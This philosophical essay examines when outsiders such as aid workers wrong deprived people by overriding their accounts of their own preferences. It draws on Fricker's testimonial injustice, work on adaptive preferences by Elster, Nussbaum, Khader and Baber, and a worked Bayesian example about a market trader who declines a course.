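# Testimonial injustice when outsiders override people's accounts of their own preferences

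## What are testimonial injustice and adaptive preferences?

Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer believes a speaker less than she deserves because of a prejudice about her social group. An adaptive preference is, roughly, a want that has shrunk to fit what a person can get. Since the 1980s, philosophers and economists have used adaptive preferences to explain why people living with hunger, danger or subjection sometimes say they are content. The two ideas conflict when an aid worker, researcher or official has to decide whether to believe what a deprived person says she wants.

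In an invented example, an aid worker offers a market trader a free place on a six-week tailoring course, and the trader turns it down. She explains that the classes run in the mornings, when her stall makes most of its money, and that two neighbours who finished the course last year are still looking for work. The aid worker thanks her and writes "conditioned to refuse" in the file.

The trader has given an account of her choice: what she wants, why she chose as she did, what her options are and what would be good for her. The aid worker is an outsider, who judges the choice without sharing the trader's circumstances. If the agency acts on the file, say by sending someone to work on her attitude, it overrides her account. One explanation is that the aid worker had every reason to believe the trader about the takings of her own stall, but didn't because he or she assumes that poor women do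 not know their own interests. Another is that years of hearing that courses are for other people have lowered what the trader lets herself hope for, and that she found the reasons about mornings and neighbours afterwards. The file entry is consistent with either explanation, and both could be true.

### Testimonial injustice

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) discusses a scene from Anthony Minghella's screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, set in the 1950s. Dickie Greenleaf has disappeared, and Marge Sherwood, who was soon to marry him, correctly suspects that his supposed friend Tom Ripley has murdered him. When she tells Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, he answers, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Fricker allows that Greenleaf may mean well and that he is trying to calm a woman under great strain. But he still misses the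 truth about his son, and he wrongs Marge in her capacity as someone who knows things.

To begin with, Marge suffers a credibility deficit, which means that the hearer takes the speaker to be less reliable than she is. On Fricker's view, hearers should match their trust in a speaker to the evidence that she is telling the truth. Prejudice more often lowers a speaker's credibility slightly than makes a hearer reject something obviously true, but a slight reduction is sometimes enough to stop the hearer from believing her. Credibility is not generally scarce in the way that money or medical care is, and Greenleaf could have believed Marge without depriving anyone else, so the wrong is not that she got less than her fair share of a scarce good.

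A credibility deficit alone is not an injustice, though. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a colleague online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and takes him for a medic. She therefore gives too little weight to his views on a question in moral philosophy, although he is also an ethicist. Fricker holds that she has made a mistake but has not wronged him, even if her search was hopelessly careless. Similarly, if an out-of-date timetable showing evening classes had made the trader's remark about mornings sound like an excuse, the aid worker would have misjudged her without doing her a testimonial injustice.

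The missing element is prejudice. In the cases that matter most to Fricker, it is identity prejudice, a prejudice about a social group, such as women or the poor, that resists contrary evidence. Fricker accepts that people need stereotypes as rules of thumb when they must judge a stranger quickly, and that some stereotypes are accurate. The problem arises when a stereotype carries a prejudice against the speaker, as when Greenleaf draws on the idea that women are too intuitive to be rational.

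Fricker also distinguishes testimonial injustices by how far the prejudice behind them reaches. Referees at a science journal who dogmatically dislike a research method do an injustice to researchers who use it, but the dislike does not follow those researchers into the rest of their lives. She calls this kind of injustice incidental. Other prejudices "track" a person through work, schooling, law, politics and sex, and the testimonial injustice they produce is systematic. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom an all-white Alabama jury convicts of rape in 1935. His lawyer has shown that the woman's attacker led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The jurors sincerely disbelieve him anyway, and the prejudice behind their disbelief also blocks him everywhere else in his life. Fricker draws on cases like his to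 define the central kind of testimonial injustice as an "identity-prejudicial credibility deficit". Incidental injustices can also ruin a life if they happen often enough, but they reveal less about the wider pattern of social injustice. The trader suffers the systematic kind if she also meets the aid worker's assumption about poor women at the clinic, the lender's office and her children's school.

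In *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker (2017) stressed that the misjudgement has to be sincere. Ripley wrongs Marge by deliberately feeding Greenleaf's prejudices so that he will dismiss her, but Ripley does not commit testimonial injustice, because he knows she is right. Greenleaf does, because he sincerely misjudges her. Fricker thinks prejudiced thinking is very ordinary but nearly always blameworthy to some degree, even when it is sincere. She also accepts that the injustice can happen before anyone speaks. If a court keeps calling expert witnesses from an old list of white men, everyone missing from the list goes unheard, although nobody has disbelieved them. An agency that designs a course for market traders without asking any of them when they work might be doing something similar.

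### Hermeneutical injustice

In other cases the speaker lacks the words to make herself understood. Fricker (2006) set out to define this problem, which she calls hermeneutical injustice (from the Greek for interpretation), in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, whose story Clanchy (2023) tells in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*. Wood worked in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University, where a promotion in 1971 brought her into regular contact with a professor who kept touching her. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic pain in one arm. She applied for a transfer, did not get one, and quit.

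When Wood claimed unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left. She could not find words for what the professor had done and said only that her reasons were "personal". The New York Department of Labor rejected her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 Wood asked a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's feminist discussion group for help, and every woman there recognised the experience. They decided to hold a public meeting and chose a new phrase for the notices, "sexual harassment".

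On Fricker's definition, a person suffers hermeneutical injustice when she cannot make an important social experience intelligible, to herself or to others, and a significant cause is that her group has had too little part in making the concepts everyone shares. It is doubtful that Wood failed to understand her own experience. Clanchy, following several earlier critics, points out that such a failure is hard to reconcile with her decision to seek out a feminist group in particular. But communication between her and the official clearly failed. Because the official may have been listening in good faith, Fricker traces this injustice to unequal power in society at large and expects only limited help from better listeners. Hermeneutical injustice also complicates the aid worker's job, because people with good reasons may give only a thin or awkward explanation of them.

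### Adaptive preferences

In the cases so far, the speaker more or less knows her own mind, and the fault lies with the hearer or the language. Work on adaptive preferences starts from the suspicion that something may have distorted the speaker's preferences themselves.

In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) took the idea of adaptive preferences from the fable of the hungry fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they are sour. In the title chapter, he uses the fox to argue against utilitarianism, the view that societies should aim at the greatest total welfare, which many economists measure by how far people get what they want. A utilitarian who measures welfare this way sees no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he does not want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them, so his not wanting them is a poor reason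 to keep them from him.

The change in the fox is neither conscious nor rational. A drive works "behind his back", a phrase Richard Holton highlights in a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book. A Stoic or a Buddhist, by contrast, deliberately sets out to want less and may be perfectly rational in doing so. Holton admits that the fable fits a little loosely, because the fox ends up with a false belief about the grapes, whereas a strict adaptive preference would be a change in his desire for them. Holton reports that Elster draws two objections to utilitarianism from the case. First, if wants can adapt without limit, any policy will satisfy them, so utilitarianism cannot help anyone choose between policies. Second, the fox would plainly have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

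This definition doesn't imply that the fox is deprived. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns observes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that it describes a mental process and includes no standard of how well a life is going. A rich man who stops liking yachts when he finds he can't afford one would have an adaptive preference.

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea of adaptive preferences to poverty. Robeyns, in LibreTexts, quotes his remark that practical possibility affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Sen argued that someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter can still score high on happiness if she has learned to take pleasure in "small mercies". He was objecting to the use of happiness as a measure of well-being. When a survey asks poor people how satisfied they are, their answers may reflect how little they have come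 to expect.

Martha Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* illustrates the argument with examples from India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage, apparently thinking that abuse was painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma did not protest when the brick kiln where she worked paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had not considered themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy until a government programme arrived. Afterwards they pressed the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum argues that habit, fear, low expectations and unjust conditions can deform what people choose and even what they wish for.

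A government that took all existing preferences at face value would have to conclude that Jayamma's wages should stay the same and that the village did not need clean water. It would miss any injustice that nobody complained about. Nussbaum objects equally to the opposite policy, which she calls platonism, of deciding what is good for people while ignoring what they want. She gives weight to the fact that the women in Andhra Pradesh were pleased with the changes and would not have gone back.

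Their case and Vasanti's are the most convincing of the three because these women revised their own earlier views. Vasanti eventually left her husband and went on to help other battered women report their cases to the police. The evidence in Jayamma's case is mostly her silence, and a worker who wanted fair pay but saw no chance of getting it would also have kept quiet.

The philosopher Serene Khader tried to keep what was useful in these ideas without treating deprived people as irrational. A review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her three-part definition of an adaptive preference. First, the preference conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, a minimal standard of living well that Khader deliberately leaves vague. Second, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for basic flourishing. Third, "we" believe that the person might be persuaded to change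 it if they examined it and experienced better conditions. The definition does not mention unconscious drives. Khader also avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she does not want to portray people as mere products of their surroundings.

The third part is worded differently elsewhere in the book. In the version Robeyns quotes in LibreTexts, the preference is one that we do not think the person would have formed in better conditions. The difference matters because an outsider can talk to someone, as Khader recommends, to find out whether she might be persuaded. But to decide what she would have wanted had she lived a different life, the outsider has to imagine that life, and prejudice can easily influence what they imagine.

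The definition sets a stricter test than the file entry does. Refusing a course that costs the trader a morning's takings and leads to no job does not conflict with her basic flourishing, so her preference would not count as adaptive. The aid worker can call it adaptive only by first rejecting what she said about the neighbours.

### The speaker or the circumstances

Part of the difficulty is that the word "preference" covers too much. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) proposes replacing it with "beliefs", "choices", "desires" and "values", partly to prevent misplaced interventions. The trader's refusal is a choice, but the aid worker has recorded it as if it revealed a damaged desire. Khader accepts that a person can choose rationally and still have an adaptive preference. In a related objection, the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical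 Reviews asks why we should say that anything is wrong with someone's preference if she is only making the best of bad options.

On Elster's definition, calling a preference adaptive is a reason to discount what the speaker says about it, as one would discount the fox's opinion of the grapes. Khader designed her definition to avoid this, and argues that people with adaptive preferences do not lack autonomy, the capacity to govern their own lives. The same reviewer is unconvinced. As the reviewer reads it, much of Khader's case is that treating people as lacking autonomy leads to disrespectful ways of helping them, and this could be true even if some of them do lack it.

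The label is also worrying because the trader is talking about herself, whereas Marge was talking about Tom Ripley and evidence could in principle have settled the matter. *You Think You Know Someone* (Henckel 2025) extends Fricker's account to disbelief of what people say about themselves. In its example, a trans woman, Viola, tells her brother that she is a woman, and he answers "no, you're not." He treats the statement itself as evidence that she is deceiving him or deluded, so she has no way of saying it that he would accept. A diagnosis of adaptive preference can leave a speaker in much the same position. Once the aid worker has decided that the trader is conditioned to refuse, her calm statement that she does not want the course looks like further evidence of the conditioning.

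The aid worker could have written that the agency offers no course at an hour when traders can attend. That would have criticized the circumstances and relied on the trader's word. By writing "conditioned to refuse", the aid worker disregarded her word. Does calling a preference adaptive discredit the person who voices it, or does it only criticize the conditions in which she has to choose?

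## Which parts of a person's account can an outsider judge better?

Whether the label discredits the speaker depends on which part of her account the outsider refuses to believe. When the market trader turned down the tailoring course, she made several claims at once, and an aid worker could reasonably accept some of them and question others. An account of a choice can contain four kinds of claim:

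- I prefer this.
- I choose it for these reasons.
- These are my real options.
- This is good for me.

The trader knew that she didn't want the course, and nobody was better placed to know what her stall made in the mornings. But the agency might have had figures on everyone who finished the course, and those would be better evidence of its value than the experience of two neighbours. An aid worker could disagree with her about the course's value without doubting that she knew what she wanted.

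### Jayamma's silence

Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, is a good case for separating the claims, because two philosophers have interpreted her silence about unequal pay in opposite ways. According to Nussbaum's *Feminism and International Development*, Jayamma spent about forty-five years at a kiln in Trivandrum, in Kerala, south India, carrying 500 to 700 bricks a day on her head, twenty at a time on a plank. She never earned more than five rupees a day. Men usually did this work for a while before moving on to moulding bricks or loading the kiln, which was lighter and paid up to twice as much. Employers did not even let women learn these skills.

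In a later chapter of the same book, Nussbaum writes that Jayamma seemed to lack both the concept of herself as a person with rights and "the sense that what was happening to her was a wrong". Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, calls this "highly speculative" and objects that Nussbaum never talked to Jayamma about what rights she believed she had.

On Baber's reading, Jayamma would gladly take a better job if anyone offered her one. She has seen how things go for other women in her position, has concluded that she has no chance, and sensibly wastes no energy on it. In Baber's ranking of her preferences, a better job without frustration comes first, her current job without frustration second, and her current job with frustration last. Since she can't get a better job, the best she can do is avoid frustration in the one she has.

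Both philosophers can explain the silence, so it can't settle the dispute, but some of what Jayamma did say is more helpful. Nussbaum reports in the introduction that Jayamma "feels she has a bad deal" but sees no way of changing it. When she became too old to carry bricks, she had no other job and no pension, yet she would not work as a servant. Her community thought such work shameful, and Jayamma added a political reason: "As a servant, your alliance is with a class that is your enemy."

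A woman who talks like this has some idea of injustice, at least between classes. She might still have seen the men's better pay as bad luck, or as the natural order. She didn't object to every hierarchy, since she was furious when her daughter married a man from a lower caste. But her remark about a bad deal doesn't fit easily with the later chapter, and it gives Baber some support.

Nussbaum was also badly placed to hear a complaint. She calls herself "doubly an outsider" because she is foreign and middle-class, though she believes curiosity and determination can make up for this, especially in someone who listens. She relied on Leela Gulati, who had already published a study of Jayamma, to introduce them and translate. She also noticed that Jayamma didn't seem interested in talking, and someone who doesn't care to talk to visitors may have plenty of thoughts about her wages that they never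 hear.

### What she prefers

A person is normally the best judge of what she prefers. Philosophers call this first-person authority, and Henckel defends a version of it in discussing Viola, the trans woman whose brother tells her that she is not a woman. Henckel accepts that people can be wrong about themselves, but argues that Viola's brother should believe her by default because she has far more evidence about her own life than he has and has spent much longer thinking about it. He would be justified in correcting her only if he knew at least as much about her as she does and his prejudices didn't determine how he weighed that evidence. Hardly anyone who "corrects" a trans person meets these conditions.

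Henckel borrows the philosopher Quassim Cassam's distinction between trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe it is raining, and substantial self-knowledge, such as knowing your own values or whether a change of career would make you happy. Substantial self-knowledge takes effort, and self-deception can get in the way. Talia Bettcher, another philosopher of trans experience, thinks that self-deception and wishful thinking are too common for people to count as experts on their own attitudes. She instead bases first-person authority on ethics and connects it to a person's autonomy. Henckel answers that experts can make mistakes and still be experts.

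Not all of this applies to preferences. Henckel warns that some of the conclusions may not hold even for other identities, such as race or disability. The point about evidence does apply, because Jayamma had forty-five years' experience of the kiln and her visitors had very little. But Henckel also trusts trans speakers because many of them have worked out who they are against enormous social pressure. A speaker whose preference suits everyone around her hasn't had to hold it against such pressure. Jayamma's acceptance of her wages suited her employer, and custom supported it. An outsider therefore has a reason to ask her more questions, but not to assume that more thought would change her answers. The trader is in a stronger position, because she turned down something free in front of the person offering it.

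Baber would give people less authority over their preferences than Henckel's argument suggests. Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. A student may enrol in Spanish when she would have chosen Sanskrit if she had heard of it. On this definition, she prefers Sanskrit without knowing it. By the same reasoning, Baber can say that Jayamma prefers a better job, whether or not she ever asked for one.

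Baber's reading is more charitable to Jayamma than Nussbaum's, but it is also an outsider's inference, drawn from Nussbaum's description and general assumptions about what rational people want. An aid worker could use the same definition against the trader by claiming that she would want the tailoring course if she were better informed. The definition needs some check on what outsiders may read into it.

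Baber looks at what people do when a better option arrives. The women in Andhra Pradesh pressed for clean water once they thought they could get it, which suggests that they had preferred it all along. Baber contrasts them with the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, phoned the prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. She later said that in such a situation your values change. Baber thinks this is what a real change of preference looks like and finds nothing similar in Nussbaum's examples.

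The check is more informative when people take up a new option, because they probably wanted it. People who turn it down may only doubt that it is real, and Baber accepts that people who have learned from experience to expect little will hesitate. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses harder cases, in which women still prefer a subordinate position after obtaining small loans, and argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber explains them satisfactorily. An agency therefore still has to ask a woman why she turned down an opportunity.

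### Why she chooses it

People are less reliable when they explain their reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses. Sometimes people did not know that something had influenced them, or even that they had responded to it.

*What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* describes the best-known example. Researchers in a shopping mall asked passers-by to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings.

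Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people in this situation rely on common ideas about what would plausibly lead someone to make such a choice, rather than looking inward and finding the cause. Shoppers expect people to choose stockings for their quality, so they mention quality. People can still be right about their reasons, but mainly when the real cause is noticeable and is something they would expect to matter.

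Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues later found an odder effect, which they named choice blindness. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, and used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Many people did not notice the switch and explained why they had chosen the face they were now holding. This finding is more troubling than the stocking study because it casts doubt on whether people know what they preferred, as well as why they preferred it.

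These results apply less to the trader than they might seem to. The shoppers knew which stockings they preferred but were mistaken about what had caused the preference. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who use the study to show that introspection is untrustworthy misidentify what introspection was supposed to reveal. The stockings were also identical, so there was no good reason for the shoppers to find. The trader was choosing between a morning's takings and a course that had not led to work for her neighbours. Lost income is an obvious and plausible cause, so by Nisbett and Wilson's own standard she could well be right.

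The shoppers were not deprived, either, so these experiments seem to show a weakness that everyone shares, which cannot justify doubting only the poor. An aid worker who discounts the trader's reasons on this evidence should also discount a donor's reasons for cutting a budget, and his or her own reasons for writing "conditioned to refuse" in the file. If a prejudice about poor women led to that entry, the aid worker might sincerely explain it in some other way.

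The reply is right, but it only rules out unequal treatment. It doesn't make anyone's reasons more reliable, and an outsider could respond by trusting everybody less. An outsider could also argue that deprivation adds a distortion beyond the weakness everyone shares. Testing that would take field evidence on how accurately poor people report on their own lives, which data from mall shoppers can't provide.

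Even where a speaker is wrong about her reasons, a listener may do no better. The researchers found the effect of position by comparing many people's choices, and they could not have found it by interviewing one shopper and trusting their impression of her. Jayamma said she refused to be a servant because of her politics, but shame may have mattered more. To find out, someone would have to compare women whose communities look down on domestic service with similar women whose communities don't, because a visitor who thinks she looks proud is only guessing at her reasons.

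Outsiders also misjudge people's reasons in a way that has little to do with introspection. Khader describes three mistakes that people make when they look for adaptive preferences, one of which is missing a trade-off that circumstances have forced on the speaker. Her example is a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV. If refusing would anger him and she would lose his income and her physical safety, she has weighed that danger against the risk of HIV and agrees because she needs to eat and be safe. An outsider who misses this may conclude that she doesn't value her health or can't stand up for herself, and send her to a class on self-esteem that doesn't address her reason.

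*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* gives an even starker case, of a mother who marries off her ten-year-old daughter. She knows child marriage is harmful and doesn't think it's good that her daughter is marrying so young, but she can't feed the girl and believes a husband with money will keep her alive. The paper argues, against the prevailing opinion, that forced trade-offs like this are not adaptive preferences. If the mother's account is accurate, a campaign to teach her about the harms of child marriage would tell her nothing new, but food might change her decision. An outsider can still object on the daughter's behalf, because being the authority on her own reasons doesn't make the mother the authority on what is good for her child.

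### What her options are

The speaker usually knows more about what she would lose by taking an option, but an outsider may know about options she has never heard of, so neither has a general advantage in judging what options she has.

Jayamma's family shows how misleading a list of options can be. One of her granddaughters earned a nursing diploma through an affirmative action programme for the lowest castes. But Nussbaum reports that corruption in the hospital system meant she would have to pay 2,500 rupees up front for even a chance at a job, which is 500 days' work at the highest wage Jayamma ever earned. The granddaughter stayed at home doing housework and sadly showed her diploma to visitors. The village office denied Jayamma herself a widow's pension because she had able-bodied sons, although they refused to support her. An official who went by the rules would have wrongly assumed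 that the family had a nurse's salary and the sons' support.

Vasanti is an example of the opposite error. Baber argues that she stayed with her violent husband because she feared homelessness more than beatings and believed that leaving would make her homeless. That belief was reasonable, since families often refused to take back a daughter in her position, but it was false. According to Nussbaum, Vasanti's brothers let her live in the family shop, found her a lawyer and lent her the money for a sewing machine. The Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), a women's union with its own bank, later helped her get a loan to repay them.

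Someone who knew about SEWA could have told Vasanti about the loans years earlier. But they would not have known whether her brothers would take her in, and might well have made the same pessimistic guess she did. Outsiders can help most when an option is new or comes from outside the community, as programmes, lenders and changes in the law often do. But they can misjudge how easy the option is to use. Baber suggests that middle-class observers grow up believing that hard work will get them almost anything, and are baffled by people who have good evidence that it won't.

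An outsider who overestimates someone's options is likely to make another mistake on Khader's list, which she calls "psychologizing the structural": mistaking a limit in a person's circumstances for a fact about her mind. The outsider doesn't believe, or never hears, what she says about her options, and so has to explain her choice by some defect in what she wants. If the kiln won't train women as moulders, Jayamma's continuing to carry bricks is no evidence about whether she would have liked to mould them.

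Nussbaum avoids this mistake when she writes about Vasanti's schooling. Vasanti could not read and did not seem to want to go back to school. Nussbaum doesn't find this surprising, because Vasanti saw no sign that education would improve her life. Many women in SEWA learned to read quickly once they saw other women working as bank tellers and union organisers. Baber explains Jayamma in almost exactly the same way, and Nussbaum could have considered that explanation in the kiln case too.

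### What is good for her

An outsider can most plausibly claim to know better when "this is good for me" depends on facts. The women in Andhra Pradesh did not think of themselves as malnourished, but a health worker could establish that they were. A doctor might have known more than Jayamma about what decades of carrying bricks can do to the neck. Neither judgement requires the outsider to think badly of the speaker, since most people don't know such things without training.

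How much a harm matters in someone's life is harder to judge. *Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018) considers whether disability is a disadvantage. Many people assume it obviously is, and many disabled people disagree. The paper treats widespread mistrust of disabled people as a serious epistemic injustice, but it points out that people often adapt to mistreatment and say they are satisfied, so taking them at their word could leave injustices in place. Still, disabled people have direct experience of life with a disability, while most of those who doubt them have only tried to imagine it. Someone who became disabled as an adult can also compare that life with the one they remember from before.

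An outsider also has to be sure that the speaker has made a judgement of this kind before disagreeing with it. Baber discusses international surveys that asked whether a husband is ever justified in beating his wife. In Rwanda, 96 per cent of women said yes. Baber suspects that many respondents were describing what the local code allowed, not what they thought right, let alone what they wanted for themselves. In Nigeria, the share of women who accepted wife-beating fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013, and Baber suggests that education and access to media had made women aware of other codes. The share could equally have fallen because many women once approved of the practice and changed their minds. A follow-up question would have distinguished between these explanations better than the trend does.

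The remaining mistake Khader describes, confusing difference with deprivation, concerns this kind of claim. The outsider mistakes an unfamiliar way of living well for a failure to live well. An outsider who looked only at income would say that Jayamma harmed herself by refusing domestic work when she had no job. But by taking the work she would have given up her standing in her community and her independence from people she regarded as enemies, and it isn't obvious that the wages would have been worth it. Still, the belief that servants are degraded may itself help keep poor women poor, so the outsider may be partly right.

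Without a clear test for telling deprivation from difference, outsiders can easily pick out the preferences they find strange. Nussbaum's partial safeguard is that governments should give people the capability to live in certain ways and leave them free not to use it. The kiln could have trained women as moulders and let them decide whether to apply. Nobody would have had to establish beforehand whether Jayamma felt wronged, and if she had applied, that would have been some direct evidence for Baber's guess about what she wanted.

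## When is discounting a person's account unjust, and when is it fair?

An outsider who knows something the speaker doesn't can disbelieve part of her account without wronging her. But two outsiders can disbelieve the same account for different reasons. Imagine that one aid worker writes "conditioned to refuse" because he assumes that poor women don't know their own interests, and nothing the market trader said would change his mind. Another aid worker has no such prejudice but has opened the wrong spreadsheet and mistaken a different course's figures for those of the tailoring course. She believes that nine in ten of its graduates found work, so the trader's remark about her neighbours sounds like an excuse, and she writes the same thing. In both cases, the agency sends someone to work on the trader's attitude.

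### Must the outsider be prejudiced?

On Fricker's view, only the prejudiced aid worker does the trader a testimonial injustice. His diagnosis meets all of Fricker's conditions, provided that he sincerely believes it. The aid worker with the wrong spreadsheet also believes the trader too little, but only because of a mistake about the course. Since prejudice in Fricker's sense resists evidence, the mistaken aid worker is likely to correct the file when someone points to the right spreadsheet, while the prejudiced one is likely to find a new reason to leave it as it is.

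In *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, Perrine quotes Fricker's argument that testimonial injustice requires prejudice because its "ethical poison" has to come from some ethical poison in the hearer's judgement. Otherwise, she fears, the injustice would be "too easy" to commit. Fricker doesn't want to say that people wrong an honest used-car salesman when they doubt him, because they are relying on a fairly accurate stereotype.

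Perrine replies that people often harm others without any bad attitude towards them. A doctor can give a patient a drug without knowing that she is allergic to it. Perrine therefore drops prejudice from the definition and says that a person suffers testimonial injustice when something interferes, in an important way, with her capacity to give knowledge. A government can do this by keeping a group out of school, and medical staff can do it by interrupting patients or never asking them anything. People can also do it to themselves. If nobody believes them, they may stop speaking, which the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls "testimony smothering". Fricker herself describes a woman who has a male colleague present her proposals because people in meetings rarely believed her when she made them.

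Perrine doesn't count disbelief alone as interference, because someone who isn't believed has still used her capacity to speak. On this view, there would be no testimonial injustice if the prejudiced aid worker had disbelieved the trader and left the file blank. But there probably would be if the incorrect spreadsheet led the agency to stop asking traders when they work.

The doctor's mistake shows that people can cause harm without a bad attitude, but not that they can commit an injustice without one. Crawford (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, notes that to harm someone is roughly to set back her interests, whereas to wrong her is to treat her in a way she had a right not to be treated. The allergic patient was harmed, but most people would want to know whether the doctor had been careless before saying that he wronged her. Perrine also admits to having no criterion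 for which interferences are important. Perrine's account is still useful because it draws attention to the trader's loss, which is as great when the cause is the wrong spreadsheet as when it is prejudice.

Crawford keeps prejudice in the definition but gives a different explanation of why it matters, based on the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if other people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Crawford applies this test to belief. When Herbert Greenleaf dismisses Marge Sherwood's suspicions as female intuition, his response fits a principle that lets hearers discount women because of prejudice. Marge has strong grounds for rejecting that principle. If hearers generally followed it, women could not take part on equal terms in giving and answering reasons, which is partly how people settle what they think and who they are. Greenleaf's best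 objection to forbidding such discounting is that resisting an ingrained prejudice takes mental effort. His sincerity doesn't help his case, since he can act from prejudice without noticing it.

Crawford's argument is about identity prejudice, but the same test seems to apply to some honest mistakes. The trader could reasonably reject a principle that let agencies record a client as conditioned without checking the facts she gave, even when a check would take one phone call and she would be the one harmed by a mistake. Only the agency's convenience weighs against her objection. Her objection would be much weaker if an aid worker had checked the figures carefully and still got them wrong. So a careless aid worker may wrong her even without committing testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. Fricker's careless ethicist, who mistook a colleague for a medic, would be easier to excuse because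 she had no power over him.

Prejudice alone may not make it unjust to dismiss someone's account, either. Crawford discusses the philosopher Ishani Maitra's example of a reader, Zara, who dismisses an opinion piece because its writer calls himself a committed member of the Tea Party, the American conservative movement. Crawford thinks Zara doesn't wrong the writer, because people don't generally owe it to strangers to be ready to believe them. An aid worker owes the trader more than Zara owes the writer, because the aid worker asked about the trader's life to decide what to do about it.

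### What the outsider assumes about her words

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, helps to locate the disbelief. Suppose that before the conversation an aid worker gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim "this choice serves her better than my alternative". The choice is refusing the course, and the alternative is taking it. The trader then says that refusing does serve her better. How much this should change the aid worker's mind depends on how likely she would be to say it if it were true, and how likely if it were false:

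P(true, given that she says it) = P(says it if true) × 0.3 ÷ [P(says it if true) × 0.3 + P(says it if false) × 0.7]

Suppose she would say that refusing serves her better with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Out of 100 traders like her, refusing is better for 30, and 27 of them say so. Refusing is worse for the other 70, but 21 of them also say it is better. So 48 traders say it is better, and 27 of them (56 per cent) are right. Her statement raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.56, so the aid worker should now think that she is probably right.

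Another aid worker might think that deprived people defend whatever they have settled for, and so assume that the trader would say it 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was true. Of the 90 traders who say it, 27 are then right and 63 are wrong. That is 30 per cent, the same as the aid worker's starting estimate, so the trader's statement has not changed it.

An aid worker could go further and assume that adaptation makes people insistent, while people who have weighed up their options admit doubts more readily. Suppose the probability of her saying it is 0.9 if it is false and 0.6 if it is true. Then 18 traders say it and are right, 63 say it and are wrong, and the probability that it is true falls to 0.22, so her defence of her choice makes the aid worker more confident that it is a bad one.

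The table also shows what should happen if the aid worker asks her and she does not say that refusing serves her better, for instance because she agrees that she ought to take the course.

| What the aid worker assumes about her | Says it if true | Says it if false | Probability after she says it | Probability after she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her word is informative | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
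| She would say it anyway | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Adaptation makes her insist | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.63 |

The last column is a problem for anyone who makes this kind of diagnosis. If the aid worker learns nothing from her refusal because she would defend it anyway, he or she should learn nothing from her agreement either. And if her insistence is a sign of conditioning, then her agreeing to take the course should make the aid worker think that refusing was probably right for her. Hardly anyone reasons like that. An aid worker is more likely to dismiss her refusal and treat her agreement as confirmation, which means using one row of the table for one answer and a different row for the other. This is inconsistent. If one answer lowers the probability, the other has to raise it, because the two results, weighted by how often each answer is given, must average 0.3. Treating every answer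 as confirmation of the diagnosis is therefore bad reasoning, whether or not prejudice is behind it.

The assumption that she would say it anyway is at least consistent, and it makes the diagnosis immune to anything she says on the matter, but not to other evidence. Suppose the agency phones the two neighbours and learns that they are indeed out of work, and that this is three times as likely if refusing the course serves the trader better than if it doesn't. The probability that refusing serves her better then rises from 0.3 to 0.56, just as it would have if the aid worker had trusted her. Someone who distrusts her word therefore has more reason to check her facts. The diagnosis is immune to all evidence only if the aid worker neither believes her nor phones the neighbours.

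Whether the aid worker is being unjust depends partly on where the numbers come from. A guess of 0.9 is a claim about how often people like the trader defend choices that are bad for them, and an agency could test it by following up people who turned courses down. An aid worker who got the number from such a study, and would change it after a better one, may be treating her fairly. If the same number comes from a belief about poor women that no study would change, it is a prejudice. Prejudice can also affect the starting point. An aid worker who accepts that the trader's word is informative, but starts at 0.1 because of a belief that poor women usually choose badly, will reach only 0.25 and remain unconvinced, even after listening to her carefully and sincerely.

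### When her words become a symptom

Taking the trader's insistence as a sign of conditioning is worse in one way than ignoring it. Fricker distinguishes informants, who tell people things, from mere sources of information, from which people work things out, as they can work out a felled tree's age from its rings. She thinks testimonial injustice demotes people from informants to sources of information. Perrine objects that this describes ordinary disbelief poorly, because hearers who don't believe a speaker usually learn nothing from what she says. That seems right about the aid worker whose estimate stays at 0.3. But when the estimate drops to 0.22, the aid worker has learned something from the trader's words, much as one learns from tree rings, so Fricker's description fits.

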